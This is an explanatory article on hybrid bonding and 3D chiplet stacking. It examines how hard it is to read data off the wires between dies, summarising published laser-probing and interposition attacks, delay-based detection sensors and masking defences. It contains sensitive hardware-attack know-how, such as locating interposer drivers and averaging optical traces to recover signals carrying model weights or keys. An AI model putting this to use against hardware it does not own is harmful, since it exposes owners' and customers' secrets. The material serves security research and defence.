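# Hybrid Bonding, 3D Stacking and Physical Access to the Wires Between Dies

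## Dies, joints and wires inside a package

Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon without solder. Copper pads in one polished surface bond to copper pads in the other, and the insulator around the pads bonds too. The pads can sit a few micrometres apart, much closer than solder contacts allow, and chipmakers use the method to stack the parts of a processor. Security researchers are interested because the connections inside a processor carry data worth stealing, and anyone with physical access to the processor can try to reach them. How much hybrid bonding hinders an attacker depends on what it replaces.

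### Why one processor becomes several dies

A die is a piece of processed silicon, one of many copies made on a single wafer. A package is the sealed part that holds one or more dies and goes onto a circuit board. For decades a processor was a single die in its package, but large processors now consist of several. A chiplet is a die designed to work with others in one package.

One reason for the split is that the machine that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer can expose only a certain area at a time, called the reticle limit, and no ordinary die can be larger than that. The other big reason is that smaller dies are less likely to contain defects. If defects fall at random with an average density D per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that have no defects is roughly e^(−AD). With an illustrative D of 0.1, about 45% of 8-square-centimetre dies are defect-free, compared with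 about 82% of 2-square-centimetre dies. The manufacturer can test the small dies, discard each bad one on its own, and assemble the processor from those that pass. Without testing, a set of four small dies would be no more likely to be defect-free than the large die, since 0.82 to the fourth power is about 45%.

Splitting a chip into chiplets also lets a designer combine parts from different foundries (companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs) in one package. *ToSHI*, a survey of security in such packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, gives the example of a memory chiplet made on one foundry's 14-nanometre process beside a processor chiplet made on another's 22-nanometre process. By 2024 AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Apple all had products containing chiplets, according to *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* by Deric, Mitard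 and colleagues.

### Front, back, and dies side by side

The front of a die carries the transistors and, above them, the layers of metal wiring that connect them. The back is silicon, which in most chips has no circuitry, though designs with backside power delivery put the power wiring there. Most high-performance processors use flip-chip mounting, in which the die lies front down so that contacts spread over its whole front can meet the package below. The back faces up towards the cooler, so removing the heatsink and metal lid exposes bare silicon. It looks like a grey mirror, but near-infrared light passes through it and reaches the transistors on the other side.

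An interposer is a slab, often of silicon, that sits under dies lying side by side and carries the wires between them. Each die rests on microbumps, which are small solder contacts. Their pitch, the distance from the centre of one contact to the centre of the next, is 35 to 55 micrometres in the commercial interfaces that Deric and colleagues describe. At a pitch of 50 micrometres, a square millimetre holds 400 contacts. A signal leaves one die through a microbump, runs a few millimetres through the interposer and enters the neighbouring die through another microbump. Chip designers call this arrangement 2.5D, a half-joking label from when true stacking still looked very difficult.

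A good example is AMD's VU9P, which Deric and colleagues examined. It is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the customer configures after purchase. Three identical dies from a 16-nanometre process sit face down on an interposer from a much older 65-nanometre process, and 17,280 wires run between each die and its neighbour. The interposer can use old technology because it only has to carry wires. This kind of interposer is called passive, while one that contains some logic is called active.

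A full interposer is expensive because it has to extend under every die. A bridge is a cheaper substitute, a small piece of silicon that carries wires only where two dies meet. The ordinary package substrate carries the remaining connections. The signal path is much the same in both, with a microbump at each end and a short horizontal wire in between.

Power also passes through the interposer, carried by vertical conductors through the silicon called through-silicon vias, or TSVs. In AMD's multi-die FPGAs, they connect the package substrate below to the dies above (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025, *ChipletQuake*). TSVs are large by chip standards. One in an interposer may be 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep, and in a 45-nanometre-generation die, a via 10 micrometres square takes up as much area as about 50 logic gates.

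### Stacks

Dies can also be stacked. *3D Integration* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) lists four types of 3D integration: stacks with TSVs through the dies, face-to-face pairs, 2.5D assemblies, and monolithic chips, in which the factory builds another layer of transistors directly on the one below. A monolithic chip has no joint between separate dies, so it is not discussed further.

In a stack of separate dies, the orientation of the dies determines where signals run and which silicon can still be physically reached. In a face-to-face stack, the fronts of the two dies meet and their wiring touches at the joint, so a signal can cross without passing through any silicon. In a flip-chip package, the pair's power and external connections come up through TSVs in the lower die. In a face-to-back stack, the front of one die meets the back of the other, so every signal between them has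 to pass through the silicon of one die by TSV. Manufacturers grind that die thin to keep the vias short. Only two dies can be face-to-face, and a third die on top has to join a back, so taller stacks always contain TSVs.

| Arrangement | Route of a signal between two dies | Where the backs of the dies lie |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side on an interposer | Microbump, a few millimetres of interposer wire, microbump | Both towards the cooler |
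| Side by side over a bridge | Microbump, wire in the bridge, microbump | Both towards the cooler |
| Face-to-face | Straight across the joint | One towards the cooler, one towards the package substrate |
| Face-to-back, both dies front down | Across the joint and through the lower die's silicon | Upper die's towards the cooler, lower die's inside the joint |

Face-to-face and face-to-back pairs can each use either microbumps or hybrid bonds. Real packages combine several arrangements. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits next to the processor in the same package, usually on the same interposer. Engineers call a package 3.5D when its processor is a hybrid-bonded stack that sits on an interposer beside memory or other dies. Some connections in a 3.5D package are micrometres long and others are millimetres long, and an attacker can choose which to target.

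### Probing and interposition

Probing means reading a signal inside a chip or package without changing the signal's path. The oldest form is a needle on a wire. *SALSy* (2023), a paper on designing chip layouts with attacks in mind, distinguishes probing from the front, through the metal wiring, from probing from the back, through the silicon. Needles are hard to use from the front because they are large compared with the wires and the gaps between them, according to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019). A focused ion beam (FIB), a tool that cuts and deposits material at sub-micrometre scale, can clear obstructions, with a precision of about 5 nanometres in the best instruments.

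Optical probing needs no contact. The attacker shines an infrared laser through the back of a die and reads the state of a transistor from the reflection. In 2024, Deric and colleagues aimed the laser at the transistors that drive the VU9P's interposer wires and recovered the waveforms they were sending to the neighbouring die. The signal followed its usual route, and its delay grew by less than a picosecond. They had to repeat the signal and average the results, which seriously limits the method for data that passes only once.

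Interposition means placing a device in the path between two dies so that it can read, alter or replay the data passing between them. The best-known recent cases come from server memory, where the path runs between a processor and a memory module on the motherboard. In the Battering RAM attack, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a small board that made different memory addresses lead to the same cells. Intel reports that this let them freely read and write memory protected by Software Guard Extensions, its scheme for keeping a program's data secret even from the operating system. The board cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

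An interposer is the slab that carries wires between dies, and nearly every large AI processor contains one or something like it. The word is easily confused with interposition, which is an attack, because researchers and Intel also call the attacker's board a "memory interposer".

Writers also differ on where to draw the line between probing and interposition. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack on servers with DDR5 memory, uses what Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes as a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) calls the same attack "physical probing". The label is understandable because the board in TEE.fail only reads. But a read-only board in the path counts as interposition, because a device there could alter and replay signals if its builder added the means, whereas a laser pointed at a transistor's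 back is not in a position to do so.

All these memory attacks happened outside the processor package. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which describes an earlier attack of the same family, states the usual assumption that the processor package and the victim's program are trusted and everything else may be hostile. The wires between dies are inside the package, so this assumption treats them as trusted too. They are safe only to the extent that the package is hard to open and hard to work on once open.

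### Who would try, and for what

The least equipped attacker is an owner who controls the machine's operating system and can use an oscilloscope, a soldering iron and cheap custom boards. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* names owners as likely attackers, since the protected memory may hold licences or other digital goods that belong to someone else. A cloud company that runs a customer's model is in a similar position. TEE.fail suits this attacker well, partly because it requires a compromised operating-system kernel, which is an obstacle for a visitor but not for the owner. After TEE.fail was published, Intel (2025) repeated that its protections are not meant to stop physical attacks of this type.

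An owner who can rent a failure-analysis laboratory has much better instruments. Chipmakers use these laboratories to find out why a part failed, so the equipment can watch individual transistors in a working chip, and some of it can cut and rewire them. Deric and colleagues assumed an attacker who possesses the device, rents the optical probing system and otherwise relies on off-the-shelf tools. Such an attack still takes money and skill.

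The third attacker is an insider, someone in manufacturing or assembly. Vashistha and colleagues observe that a foundry receives a chiplet's complete layout and test patterns, and so could add hidden circuitry, while the buyer who assembles the package gets neither the layout nor the test patterns. Monfared and colleagues add the risk that someone swaps one die for another. According to *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026), a hostile chiplet inside the package could snoop on, forge, modify or divert traffic, or act as a man in the middle between other chiplets. The insider never has to open a finished package, but may never see the part again after it ships, in which case the planted device needs a way to send out what it collects. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) propose one solution, a radio chiplet that picks up a neighbour's emissions with the antenna it has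 for ordinary communication. They have tested the idea only in simulation.

In an AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models, the obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. They move repeatedly from HBM to the processor dies while the model runs, so they cross the package's internal wires in bulk. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a precedent for stealing weights through hardware leakage, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted them using patterns in encrypted memory, but a line in a blog's timeline is weak evidence. Encryption keys are a smaller target and often a better one, because a key is used in every operation and a few hundred bits unlock everything encrypted under it. However, an attacker who can only read the wires between dies cannot get a key that never leaves its die.

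A chip also holds an identity secret, the key it uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, of what it is and what software it is running. Customers rely on the attestation when they send confidential data or a valuable model to somebody else's machine. A thief who has the key can sign a valid attestation for a machine that has no protections. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how researchers used software alone to extract the seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, so stronger joints between dies would not have prevented the attack.

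Hybrid bonding removes the solder bumps and the millimetres of wire between two dies, and may remove the practical places to probe along with them. If it does, attackers will look elsewhere in the stack, above all at the thinned silicon and the vias that pass through it. Copper pads a few micrometres apart also leave no slot for a 50-euro interposition board. But somebody still has to bond the dies together, and it is unclear whether inserting a device has become harder for everyone or only for people outside the factory. Deric and colleagues noted in 2024 that many published attacks on chiplets were still theoretical, and stacked parts have had less testing than parts like the VU9P.

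## Why interposer wires are easy to read

Hybrid bonding replaces microbumps and interposer wires, so how much secrecy it adds depends on how easily an attacker who holds the package could read those older connections. How easy a wire is to read depends on its length, the size of the transistor that drives it, its distance from neighbouring wires, how easily someone can guess its purpose from where it runs, and whether a needle or a beam of light can reach it from outside.

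### Long wires and large drivers

Longer wires have more capacitance, so their drivers have to supply more charge to change the voltage. In *Know Time to Die* (2022), Deric and Holcomb estimated this capacitance from published energy figures. Raising a capacitance C to a voltage V draws an energy of CV² from the supply. Intel's interface between neighbouring dies uses about 0.85 picojoules per bit at 0.9 volts, so C is about 1 picofarad for the microbumps and the wire together. A 50-micrometre wire inside a die has perhaps 10 femtofarads, a hundred times less. Designers therefore give interposer wires much larger driving transistors, which are larger targets.

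A probe also disturbs the signal less on a wire with high capacitance. Deric and Holcomb put the capacitance of a sophisticated probe at 0.04 picofarads. On an interposer wire, that adds 4% to the load, so the signal would arrive about 4% later and the chip would probably keep working. On the 50-micrometre wire, the same probe would make the load five times as large, and the circuit might fail before the attacker could read anything.

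Wire spacing matters mostly to someone probing with a needle. On the VU9P, 17,280 wires cross a boundary 26 millimetres long, which is one wire for every 1.5 micrometres of die edge, spread over four layers of metal. That is tight for a needle but wide compared with the lowest wiring layers of a 16-nanometre die, where wires repeat at intervals of less than a tenth of a micrometre.

An interposer wire's purpose is also fairly easy to guess. Designers tend to split a processor by function, so the connection between two dies is likely to be a main data channel. Its wires cross where the two dies face each other. Khan, Xi and Asadizanjani (2022) write in *Physical Security Roadmap for Heterogeneous Integration Technology* that all of a package's data, including sensitive data, may pass through its interposer.

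The wires are still difficult to touch. They run underneath the dies and across the narrow gap between them, and the interposer's silicon and the package substrate block access from below. But an attacker can read a wire with a laser, without touching it. The wire's driver is in one of the dies, and the back of that die faces the cooler. The voltage on the wire is also present in the driver, so the attacker needs only a clear view of the driver's transistors and doesn't have to reach the wire with a needle or load it electrically.

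### Reading a transistor with infrared light

In optical probing, an infrared beam enters through the back of the die, crosses the transistor, reflects off the metal behind it and comes back out. The electric fields and currents in the transistor slightly change how it absorbs and refracts light, so the brightness of the returning beam changes with the voltage. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues report in *No Place to Hide* that this change is around 100 parts per million and usually close to linear in the voltage, so the light detector's trace has the same shape as the voltage inside the chip.

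The wavelength matters because the attacker wants to read the circuit without disturbing it. Light with a wavelength below about 1.1 micrometres can free electrons in silicon, and the resulting current may flip a bit. At 1.3 micrometres, which failure-analysis microscopes commonly use, each photon has too little energy to free electrons, so the beam only warms the spot it hits.

A change of 100 parts per million is hard to see against the detector's noise, so the attacker makes the chip repeat the same operation and averages the recordings. The signal is identical in every run, so its sum grows in proportion to the number of runs N, while random noise partly cancels and grows only as √N. Averaging therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N, or tenfold for a hundred runs. To align the recordings in time, the attacker needs a trigger, an event that marks the same moment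 in each run.

To find the right transistor, the attacker scans the beam across an area and maps only the part of the reflection that varies at one chosen frequency. Anything switching at that frequency shows up as a bright spot. Lohrke and colleagues, who believed they were the first to use laser probing against a security chip, used such maps to read a key from an FPGA made on a 60-nanometre process. They reset the chip repeatedly. Each register (a circuit that stores one bit) that received a 1 rose and fell once per reset, while those that received a 0 did not change, so only the ones showed as bright spots on a map made at the reset frequency. Deric and colleagues recount that the same four researchers later extracted the full decrypted configuration of a 28-nanometre FPGA by optical probing.

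### The VU9P experiment

Deric and colleagues tested whether the large drivers at the edge of a chiplet were easier to read than the ordinary circuits inside it. They removed the heatsink and lid from a VU9P and put the board under a Hamamatsu PHEMOS-X, a commercial failure-analysis microscope with a 1.3-micrometre laser. They expect an attacker to rent a microscope of this class.

The three dies together measure about 35 by 26 millimetres and contain billions of transistors, so most of the work was finding the right ones. Busy transistors give off faint infrared light that a camera can pick up, so the researchers configured blocks of oscillators on the chip as beacons. They used these to find the edge where two dies meet. They then made the drivers switch at 100 megahertz and used the laser to map where that frequency appeared. By toggling one wire at a time, they could tell which spot belonged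 to which wire.

The researchers took a couple of hours to locate individual drivers on an unfamiliar chip. After that they could recognise the columns of drivers by sight within minutes, without the laser map, because of their distinctive layout. They could not do the same with registers in the ordinary logic, which are too small to pick out. In a map of 24 interposer drivers beside 32 ordinary registers, the drivers looked much bigger, and each spot on the register side was two registers that the microscope could not separate.

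They then parked the beam on single transistors and recorded waveforms, averaging 5, 25 and 100 runs. Both kinds of circuit gave readable signals that improved with repetition. In the conference version of the work, going from 5 runs to 100 raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.5 to 12.3 for a register and from 11.2 to 34.1 for a driver.

The driver's advantage was small at first and grew with averaging. If the noise were purely random, a ratio of amplitudes should improve about 4.5 times when the number of runs goes from 5 to 100. The driver's ratio improved 3.0 times and the register's only 1.3 times. A likely reason is that the laser spot, roughly a micrometre wide, also covers the register's neighbours. If they switch the same way in every run, averaging doesn't remove their signal. A large driver fills more of the spot, so its neighbours interfere less. Deric and colleagues note that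 an attacker could also read internal registers with longer scans at higher resolution, but they showed that reading the interposer wires takes much less effort.

### Detecting the laser

A chip might detect probing because it delays signals, and the receiving die can measure when they arrive. A needle causes the delay by adding capacitance to the wire, and a laser does so by heating the driver.

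Deric and colleagues built two such sensors. The first sends a known pattern across the interposer and shifts the receiving die's clock in steps of about 14 picoseconds until the receiver samples a rising edge correctly half the time. The clock offset at that point is the wire's delay. This sensor needs exclusive use of the wire while it measures. The second works while the wire carries data, by feeding the arriving signal into a chain of 240 small delay stages and counting how many it passes through. To cancel out temperature changes across the whole chip, each sensor also timed a distant control wire that the laser did not touch and reported the difference.

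With the laser at its full 80 milliwatts, the difference changed by 0.792 picoseconds and the delay chain's reading shifted by 0.413 of a stage. Both sensors detected the laser once the researchers had averaged enough readings. However, the change built up over about a second, much as ordinary warming would, and it shrank in proportion as the laser power fell. Because the drivers are easy to read, an attacker could turn the laser down and still get a signal.

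In Deric and Holcomb's earlier measurements on the same model of FPGA, a signal took about 673 picoseconds to cross on average, so the laser's 0.792 picoseconds added little more than a tenth of a percent. They estimated, but did not test, that a needle would add 4%, or about 27 picoseconds, over thirty times as much as the laser. They also found that the wires slowed by about 1 picosecond per degree Celsius on average, with individual wires ranging from 0.65 to 1.38. A control wire cancels only the drift that both wires share. If the probed wire and its control came from opposite ends of that range, a one-degree change across the chip would shift the difference between their delays by about 0.7 picoseconds, nearly as much as the laser adds. Deric and Holcomb could correct for much of this drift because it is close to linear, but the correction would have to be very accurate.

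Deric and Holcomb wanted to fingerprint a package. Tiny manufacturing differences give every set of interposer wires its own pattern of delays, and a die could store that pattern and check later whether its neighbour or the interposer had changed. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), a patent granted in June of that year, covers a scheme of this type. The fingerprint distinguishes chips very well. Over 144 pairs of wires, the summed differences averaged 848 picoseconds between chips and 68 between two readings of the same chip. But two readings of the same chip sometimes differed by as much as 124 picoseconds in total, so the change caused by a needle on a single wire could go unnoticed. Deric and Holcomb therefore suggest that detecting a probe may require a test that looks at a few wires at a time. Repeat readings of a single pair differed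 by about 0.5 picoseconds on average, so a needle would be obvious and a laser would be borderline detectable.

Other studies report more success in detecting lasers. According to *LaserEscape* (2024), delay sensors reliably detect optical probing on a 28-nanometre FPGA. *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors* (Alioto, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a detection margin of well over six standard deviations on a 28-nanometre test chip, with 4.35% more area. These results need not contradict the VU9P measurements, because both studies tested circuits inside a single die. On the VU9P, the beam warmed only the driver at one end of a long path, and the rest of the path diluted the effect. The leakage method would be worth trying on the drivers themselves.

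Ageing also affects any delay sensor. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *NonSense*, ran a 28-nanometre FPGA for 535 hours at 85 degrees with its supply voltage 20% too high, to simulate long use. The output of a delay-chain sensor fell by 44%, mostly in the first 100 hours. That is a much larger change than a laser causes, but it is slow, so it should have little effect on a sensor that compares readings taken a minute apart. It is a bigger problem for schemes that compare today's delays with a baseline stored when the chip was new, although timing wires in pairs, as Deric and Holcomb do, cancels the ageing that both wires share.

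### Masking the data

Since detection looked unreliable, Deric and colleagues proposed making averaging ineffective instead. For each data bit d, the sending die generates a random bit r and transmits both r and the exclusive-or of d and r, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The receiving die uses r to recover d. Because r is 1 half of the time, the exclusive-or is too, whatever d is. An attacker who averages it over many runs gets a flat line midway between the two voltage levels. Resetting the chip to replay the data does not help, because the generator produces a new random stream each time.

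Deric and colleagues propose masking many data wires with one random stream to save wires. They acknowledge that this would be bad practice in encryption, but they only want to stop an attacker from adding up measurements from repeated runs. They report no test of the scheme.

The protection depends on the attacker watching one wire at a time. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, exclusive-or becomes multiplication. One wire then carries D×R and the other carries R, and their product is D because R×R is always 1. An attacker who recorded both wires in the same run could multiply the traces and average the products over many runs. Multiplying two noisy traces makes the noise much worse, so this would take far more runs. The microscope in the experiment also reads only one spot at a time. Two needles with clean signals would need only one run. This may be why the longer version of the proposal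 puts delay sensors on the wires that carry the random stream, since a needle disturbs the delay much more than a laser does.

Full encryption between dies does not have this weakness, but it takes more silicon area than masking, which needs little because it defends against so little. Deric and Holcomb mention a commercial product that sets up secure channels between chiplets, but they expect it to be limited to systems that can justify the extra area.

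### How far the result reaches

One important limit of the VU9P result is that the attacker must replay the data. Amini, Kiyan and colleagues (2023), in *Electrons vs. Photons*, caution that an attacker cannot always make a chip repeat an operation or access the control signals needed to do so. How much this matters depends on the secret. A model's weights are the same every time the model runs, so each run repeats the data and the attacker mainly needs a trigger, whereas a customer's prompt may cross the wires only once.

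Freezing the chip may loosen the replay limit. *Chypnosis* (2025) builds on a laser technique that images static signals, whereas ordinary optical probing needs changing ones. Cetin and colleagues explain that a fast enough drop in supply voltage stops a chip's clock while its registers keep their contents, which gives the laser as long as it needs. Masking would not protect against this, since the masked bit and its random mask would be frozen together. But the demonstrations were on single-die FPGAs, and each freeze captures only the bits on the wires at that instant. That may be enough for a key, but reading many gigabytes of weights this way would be very slow.

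The target was also a reconfigurable chip, so the researchers could fill it with beacons and make any wire switch on command, which an attacker could not do on a fixed-function processor. Deric and colleagues argue that the steps would be much the same on such a processor, with the attacker practising on a second copy of the chip, looking for repeated structures and choosing inputs that make wires switch at known frequencies. This is plausible because the drivers would still be large and near the die edge, but they did not demonstrate it, and the attack would probably take longer than the couple of hours they needed.

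Heat is also a problem. Without its heatsink, the VU9P idled at 65 to 75 degrees, almost 40 degrees hotter than normal, and the researchers moved much of the data handling to a second board to keep it from overheating. A large AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts when it runs a model and could not run for long without a heatsink. An attacker would need to cool the silicon with something they could see through, or make the chip do much less work than normal.

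Finally, the experiment probed drivers without touching any wires. It needed a clear view of the backs of the dies, which stacking can block. The argument that a needle could read an interposer wire still rests on Deric and Holcomb's capacitance estimate. Deric's dissertation, *Evaluation of Defense and Attack Strategies for Chiplet-Based Systems* (2025), calls the VU9P work the first documented probing attack on a chiplet-based FPGA. No other group appears to have published a replication. In 2026, Di Natale and colleagues still cited the VU9P work as their example of contactless probing in chiplet systems.

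### What to expect from bridges

By the same reasoning, the wires in a bridge should be about as easy to read optically as those in a full interposer. The dies still lie side by side with their backs towards the cooler, and each signal still has to charge two microbumps and a wire. The estimate of 1 picofarad comes from the interface Intel built for its bridges. The drivers might even be easier to find, because a bridge lies only under the facing edges of two dies. Intel's Stratix 10 FPGA has 256 wires per millimetre of that edge, and the design allows for 1,024. The shielding around those wires does not hide the transistors from a laser.

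The wire should be harder to contact because the bridge is embedded in the package substrate. Shorter wires would also allow smaller drivers, and a newer manufacturing process would shrink the drivers further. The optical prediction could therefore fail on future parts even if it holds today.

No published experiment seems to have tested how easily data can be read from interposer wires. The closest work is *EOTPR Fine pitch probing for die-to-die interconnect failure analysis* (2025), which describes how engineers located a defect in a wire running through a silicon bridge. EOTPR sends very short electrical pulses down a wire and times the echoes from any break. The engineers had no direct access to these connections from the package substrate, so they exposed the bumps and contacted them. This took little preparation, but they were looking for a fault and read no data.

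## What a hybrid bond removes

Interposer wires need large drivers because they are long, and those drivers are easy to read. A hybrid bond can replace such a wire with a copper joint a few micrometres tall. How much this hinders an attacker depends on how tightly the joint closes, how many signals cross it, and where those signals run on either side of it.

### Making the joint

Each of the two surfaces starts as a layer of insulator, usually silicon dioxide. The manufacturer etches small cavities into it, fills them with copper and polishes away the excess with a liquid that contains abrasive particles and reactive chemicals. This leaves copper pads set into a smooth insulator. The surface has to be extremely flat, and Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) puts the allowed variation at about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

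Manufacturers also use the polishing to leave the copper a few nanometres lower than the insulator. Copper expands much more than silicon dioxide when heated, so pads that started level with the insulator would push the two surfaces apart in the oven.

Next, a plasma makes the insulator reactive. *Assessment of the Risk of Crack Formation at a Hybrid Bonding Interface* describes how the plasma leaves unfinished chemical bonds on the surface, which pick up hydrogen from the air. The bonding machine then lines up the two surfaces and brings them together at room temperature. Only the insulator touches at this stage, and weak attraction between molecules holds it. The step needs no pressure or adhesive, according to *Hybrid Bonding Solutions*, a page from Adeia, which licenses the process.

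Finally, the manufacturer heats the stack, usually to between 200 and 300 °C. The insulator bond gets stronger and keeps the pads aligned while the copper expands. The pads meet, and copper atoms diffuse across the boundary until each pair of pads is one piece of metal. Copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree, so heating a pad 2 micrometres deep by 250 degrees makes it about 8 nanometres taller. The same depth of silicon dioxide expands by about a quarter of a nanometre. Two facing pads can therefore close a gap of roughly 16 nanometres.

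The margin for error in the copper's height is small. According to *YAP+* (Chen and Gupta, 2025), a model for predicting what share of bonds will succeed, if the copper sits too low, the pads don't meet properly and the connection may stay open. If it sits too high, the swelling copper can peel the insulator apart. Dirt is just as harmful, because a particle 1 micrometre thick can hold the surfaces apart over a circle hundreds of micrometres wide. With contacts 9 micrometres apart, a gap 200 micrometres wide would cover nearly 400 of them.

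Hybrid bonding leaves no room between the dies for a probe needle, and even a speck of dust can ruin the process. *The Future of Electronics Packaging Is Chiplet Architecture*, by Arjunamahanthi, Kottur and colleagues, gives the height of solder microbumps as 20 to 30 micrometres and that of hybrid joints as 5 micrometres or less. Epoxy fills the space around microbumps, while solid insulator surrounds the copper in a hybrid joint. To touch a pad in a hybrid bond, an attacker would have to go through one of the dies or break the bond.

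### Whole wafers or single dies

Manufacturers can bond two whole wafers and cut them up afterwards, or cut up one wafer first and place its dies one by one on the other.

Wafer-to-wafer bonding is fast and accurate because the machine aligns the two wafers only once. However, the dies on both wafers have to be the same size, and defective dies get bonded too. If 82% of the dies on each wafer work, as in the earlier example of 2-square-centimetre dies, only about 67% of the pairs will have two working dies. That loss is tolerable for small or repetitive parts, and Adeia lists image sensors and flash memory among the uses.

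Die-to-wafer bonding avoids the problem because the manufacturer tests the dies first and places only the good ones. The dies can also differ in size and come from different factories, so this is the usual method for stacking chiplets. But the machine must pick up, align and place each die separately. Tom's Hardware reports that bonders from Besi, a Dutch equipment maker, place around 2,000 dies an hour. Thin dies also bend. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) write in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* that a die 50 micrometres thick or less can be curved on purpose so that its centre touches first and the bond spreads outwards, pushing the air out. They consider die-to-wafer bonding ready for mass production, though several of them work for Besi or for NHanced, a company that sells bonding services.

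The bonding method affects how closely the contacts can be spaced. At a packaging conference in May 2026, the Belgian research institute imec and the equipment maker EV Group showed wafer-to-wafer bonds at a pitch of 200 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware. The best die-to-wafer result there was a pitch of 1 micrometre, from the French institute CEA-Leti.

### Counting contacts and signals

On a square grid, each contact takes up one pitch by one pitch, so a square millimetre holds 1/pitch² contacts, with the pitch in millimetres. A microbump pitch of 40 micrometres gives 1/0.04², or 625 contacts. Halving the pitch quadruples the number.

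| Pitch | Where it occurs | Contacts per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 40 µm | Typical microbumps | 625 |
| 9 µm | TSMC from 2023; Intel's Clearwater Forest | 12,300 |
| 6 µm | TSMC from 2025 | 27,800 |
| 4.5 µm | TSMC, planned for 2029 | 49,400 |
| 3 µm | Intel's planned second generation | 111,000 |
| 1 µm | CEA-Leti, die-to-wafer research | 1 million |
| 0.2 µm | imec and EV Group, wafer-to-wafer research | 25 million |

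The pitches for TSMC, the largest foundry, and for Intel come from Tom's Hardware. Clearwater Forest is an Intel server processor that began shipping in the first half of 2026. Two other announcements are consistent with the arithmetic. TSMC (2026) says that stacks of its planned A14 dies will have 1.8 times the connection density of stacks of its N2 dies, and reducing the pitch from 6 to 4.5 micrometres gives a factor of 1.78. When TSMC presented research on a 3-micrometre pitch in 2022, it claimed 100,000 pads per square millimetre, according to SemiAnalysis' *Packaging Developments from ECTC*.

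Products lag behind the roadmaps. SemiAnalysis gives a pitch of 17 micrometres for AMD's first hybrid-bonded product, which works out at about 3,500 contacts per square millimetre. Fujitsu's Monaka processor, due for volume production in 2027, uses a 9-micrometre pitch, although TSMC already offers 6. Most HBM still uses microbumps.

Not every contact carries a signal. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* gives about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for face-to-face stacking and 1,500 for face-to-back. It attributes the 1,500 figure to Broadcom, which designs processors for other companies, and describes it as what a real design can achieve. The article doesn't specify the pitch for the 14,000 figure, but it can't be 9 micrometres, which allows only 12,300 contacts per square millimetre. At 6 micrometres, about half of the contacts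 would carry signals.

Chen and Gupta explain that many of the remaining pads supply power or connect to ground, and designers use large numbers of them to keep the voltage steady. Others are spares that take over a signal if its main pad fails. Many pads are dummies that carry nothing. Copper and insulator wear down at different rates during polishing, so manufacturers add dummies to spread the copper evenly and keep the surface flat.

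Face-to-back stacks have far fewer signals between dies because each signal needs a TSV, and placing TSVs densely in logic takes space from transistors. A fine bonding pitch doesn't help much when the number of TSVs limits the number of signals.

Dummy pads make an attacker's search harder because they have the same size and spacing as the working ones, so a picture of the joint would not show which are which. The location of the signals is also less predictable. On the VU9P, the drivers sat in recognisable columns where the dies meet. At 14,000 signals per square millimetre, all 17,280 wires between two of its dies would fit into about 1.2 square millimetres, and a designer could put them anywhere the dies overlap. However, an attacker who found that patch would have every signal close together.

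### Shorter paths and smaller drivers

Signals on an interposer travel for millimetres, even in designs meant to shorten the path. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a custom memory interface by the chip designer Marvell that cuts the interposer path from 6.5 millimetres to 1.5. The shortened path is still 300 times as long as a 5-micrometre hybrid joint.

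A hybrid bond puts a much smaller electrical load on its driver. Chen and Gupta cite less than 0.05 picojoules per bit for hybrid bonding, compared with 0.85 for Intel's side-by-side interface. If both run at 0.9 volts, the formula CV² gives capacitances of at most about 0.06 picofarads for the hybrid bond and about 1 picofarad for Intel's interface. A driver about one-seventeenth as strong could then switch the signal just as fast.

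The needle probe that Deric and Holcomb expected to add 4% to the load of an interposer wire would add at least 65% to the load of the hybrid-bonded connection. Even if an attacker could get a needle to the joint, the added load would slow the signal so much that the circuit might fail, and a simple delay sensor would probably detect the slowdown.

The effect on optical probing is less clear. A smaller driver is harder to pick out and fills less of the laser spot. A driver for a hybrid bond might look more like one of the VU9P's ordinary registers. But those registers still gave readable waveforms, so the attacker would have an ordinary target instead of an unusually easy one.

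These estimates leave out the wiring inside each die. A signal that travels a long way across its own die before reaching the joint still needs a strong driver or a chain of smaller ones. The orientation of the stack probably matters too. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs* repeats Broadcom's claim that face-to-face stacking uses 90% less power in the connections between dies than face-to-back. If the vendor's figure is roughly right and energy is proportional to capacitance, a face-to-back connection has about ten times the capacitance and should need correspondingly larger drivers. Nobody appears to have published optical measurements of the drivers in a hybrid-bonded product.

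### The argument that nothing is left to probe

The argument that stacking removes the places to probe depends on three premises:

1. No wire runs sideways between the dies.
2. Nobody can open the joint and keep the circuit working.
3. Nobody can read the signal anywhere else.

All three premises have to be true. If the joint can't be opened but the signal also appears in a transistor that a laser can reach, the attacker has no reason to open the joint. Experiments are needed to find out whether the joint survives opening and what leaks through the silicon, the vias and the chip's emissions. The premise about sideways wires depends on layout, so it can be checked against the stacks that companies build.

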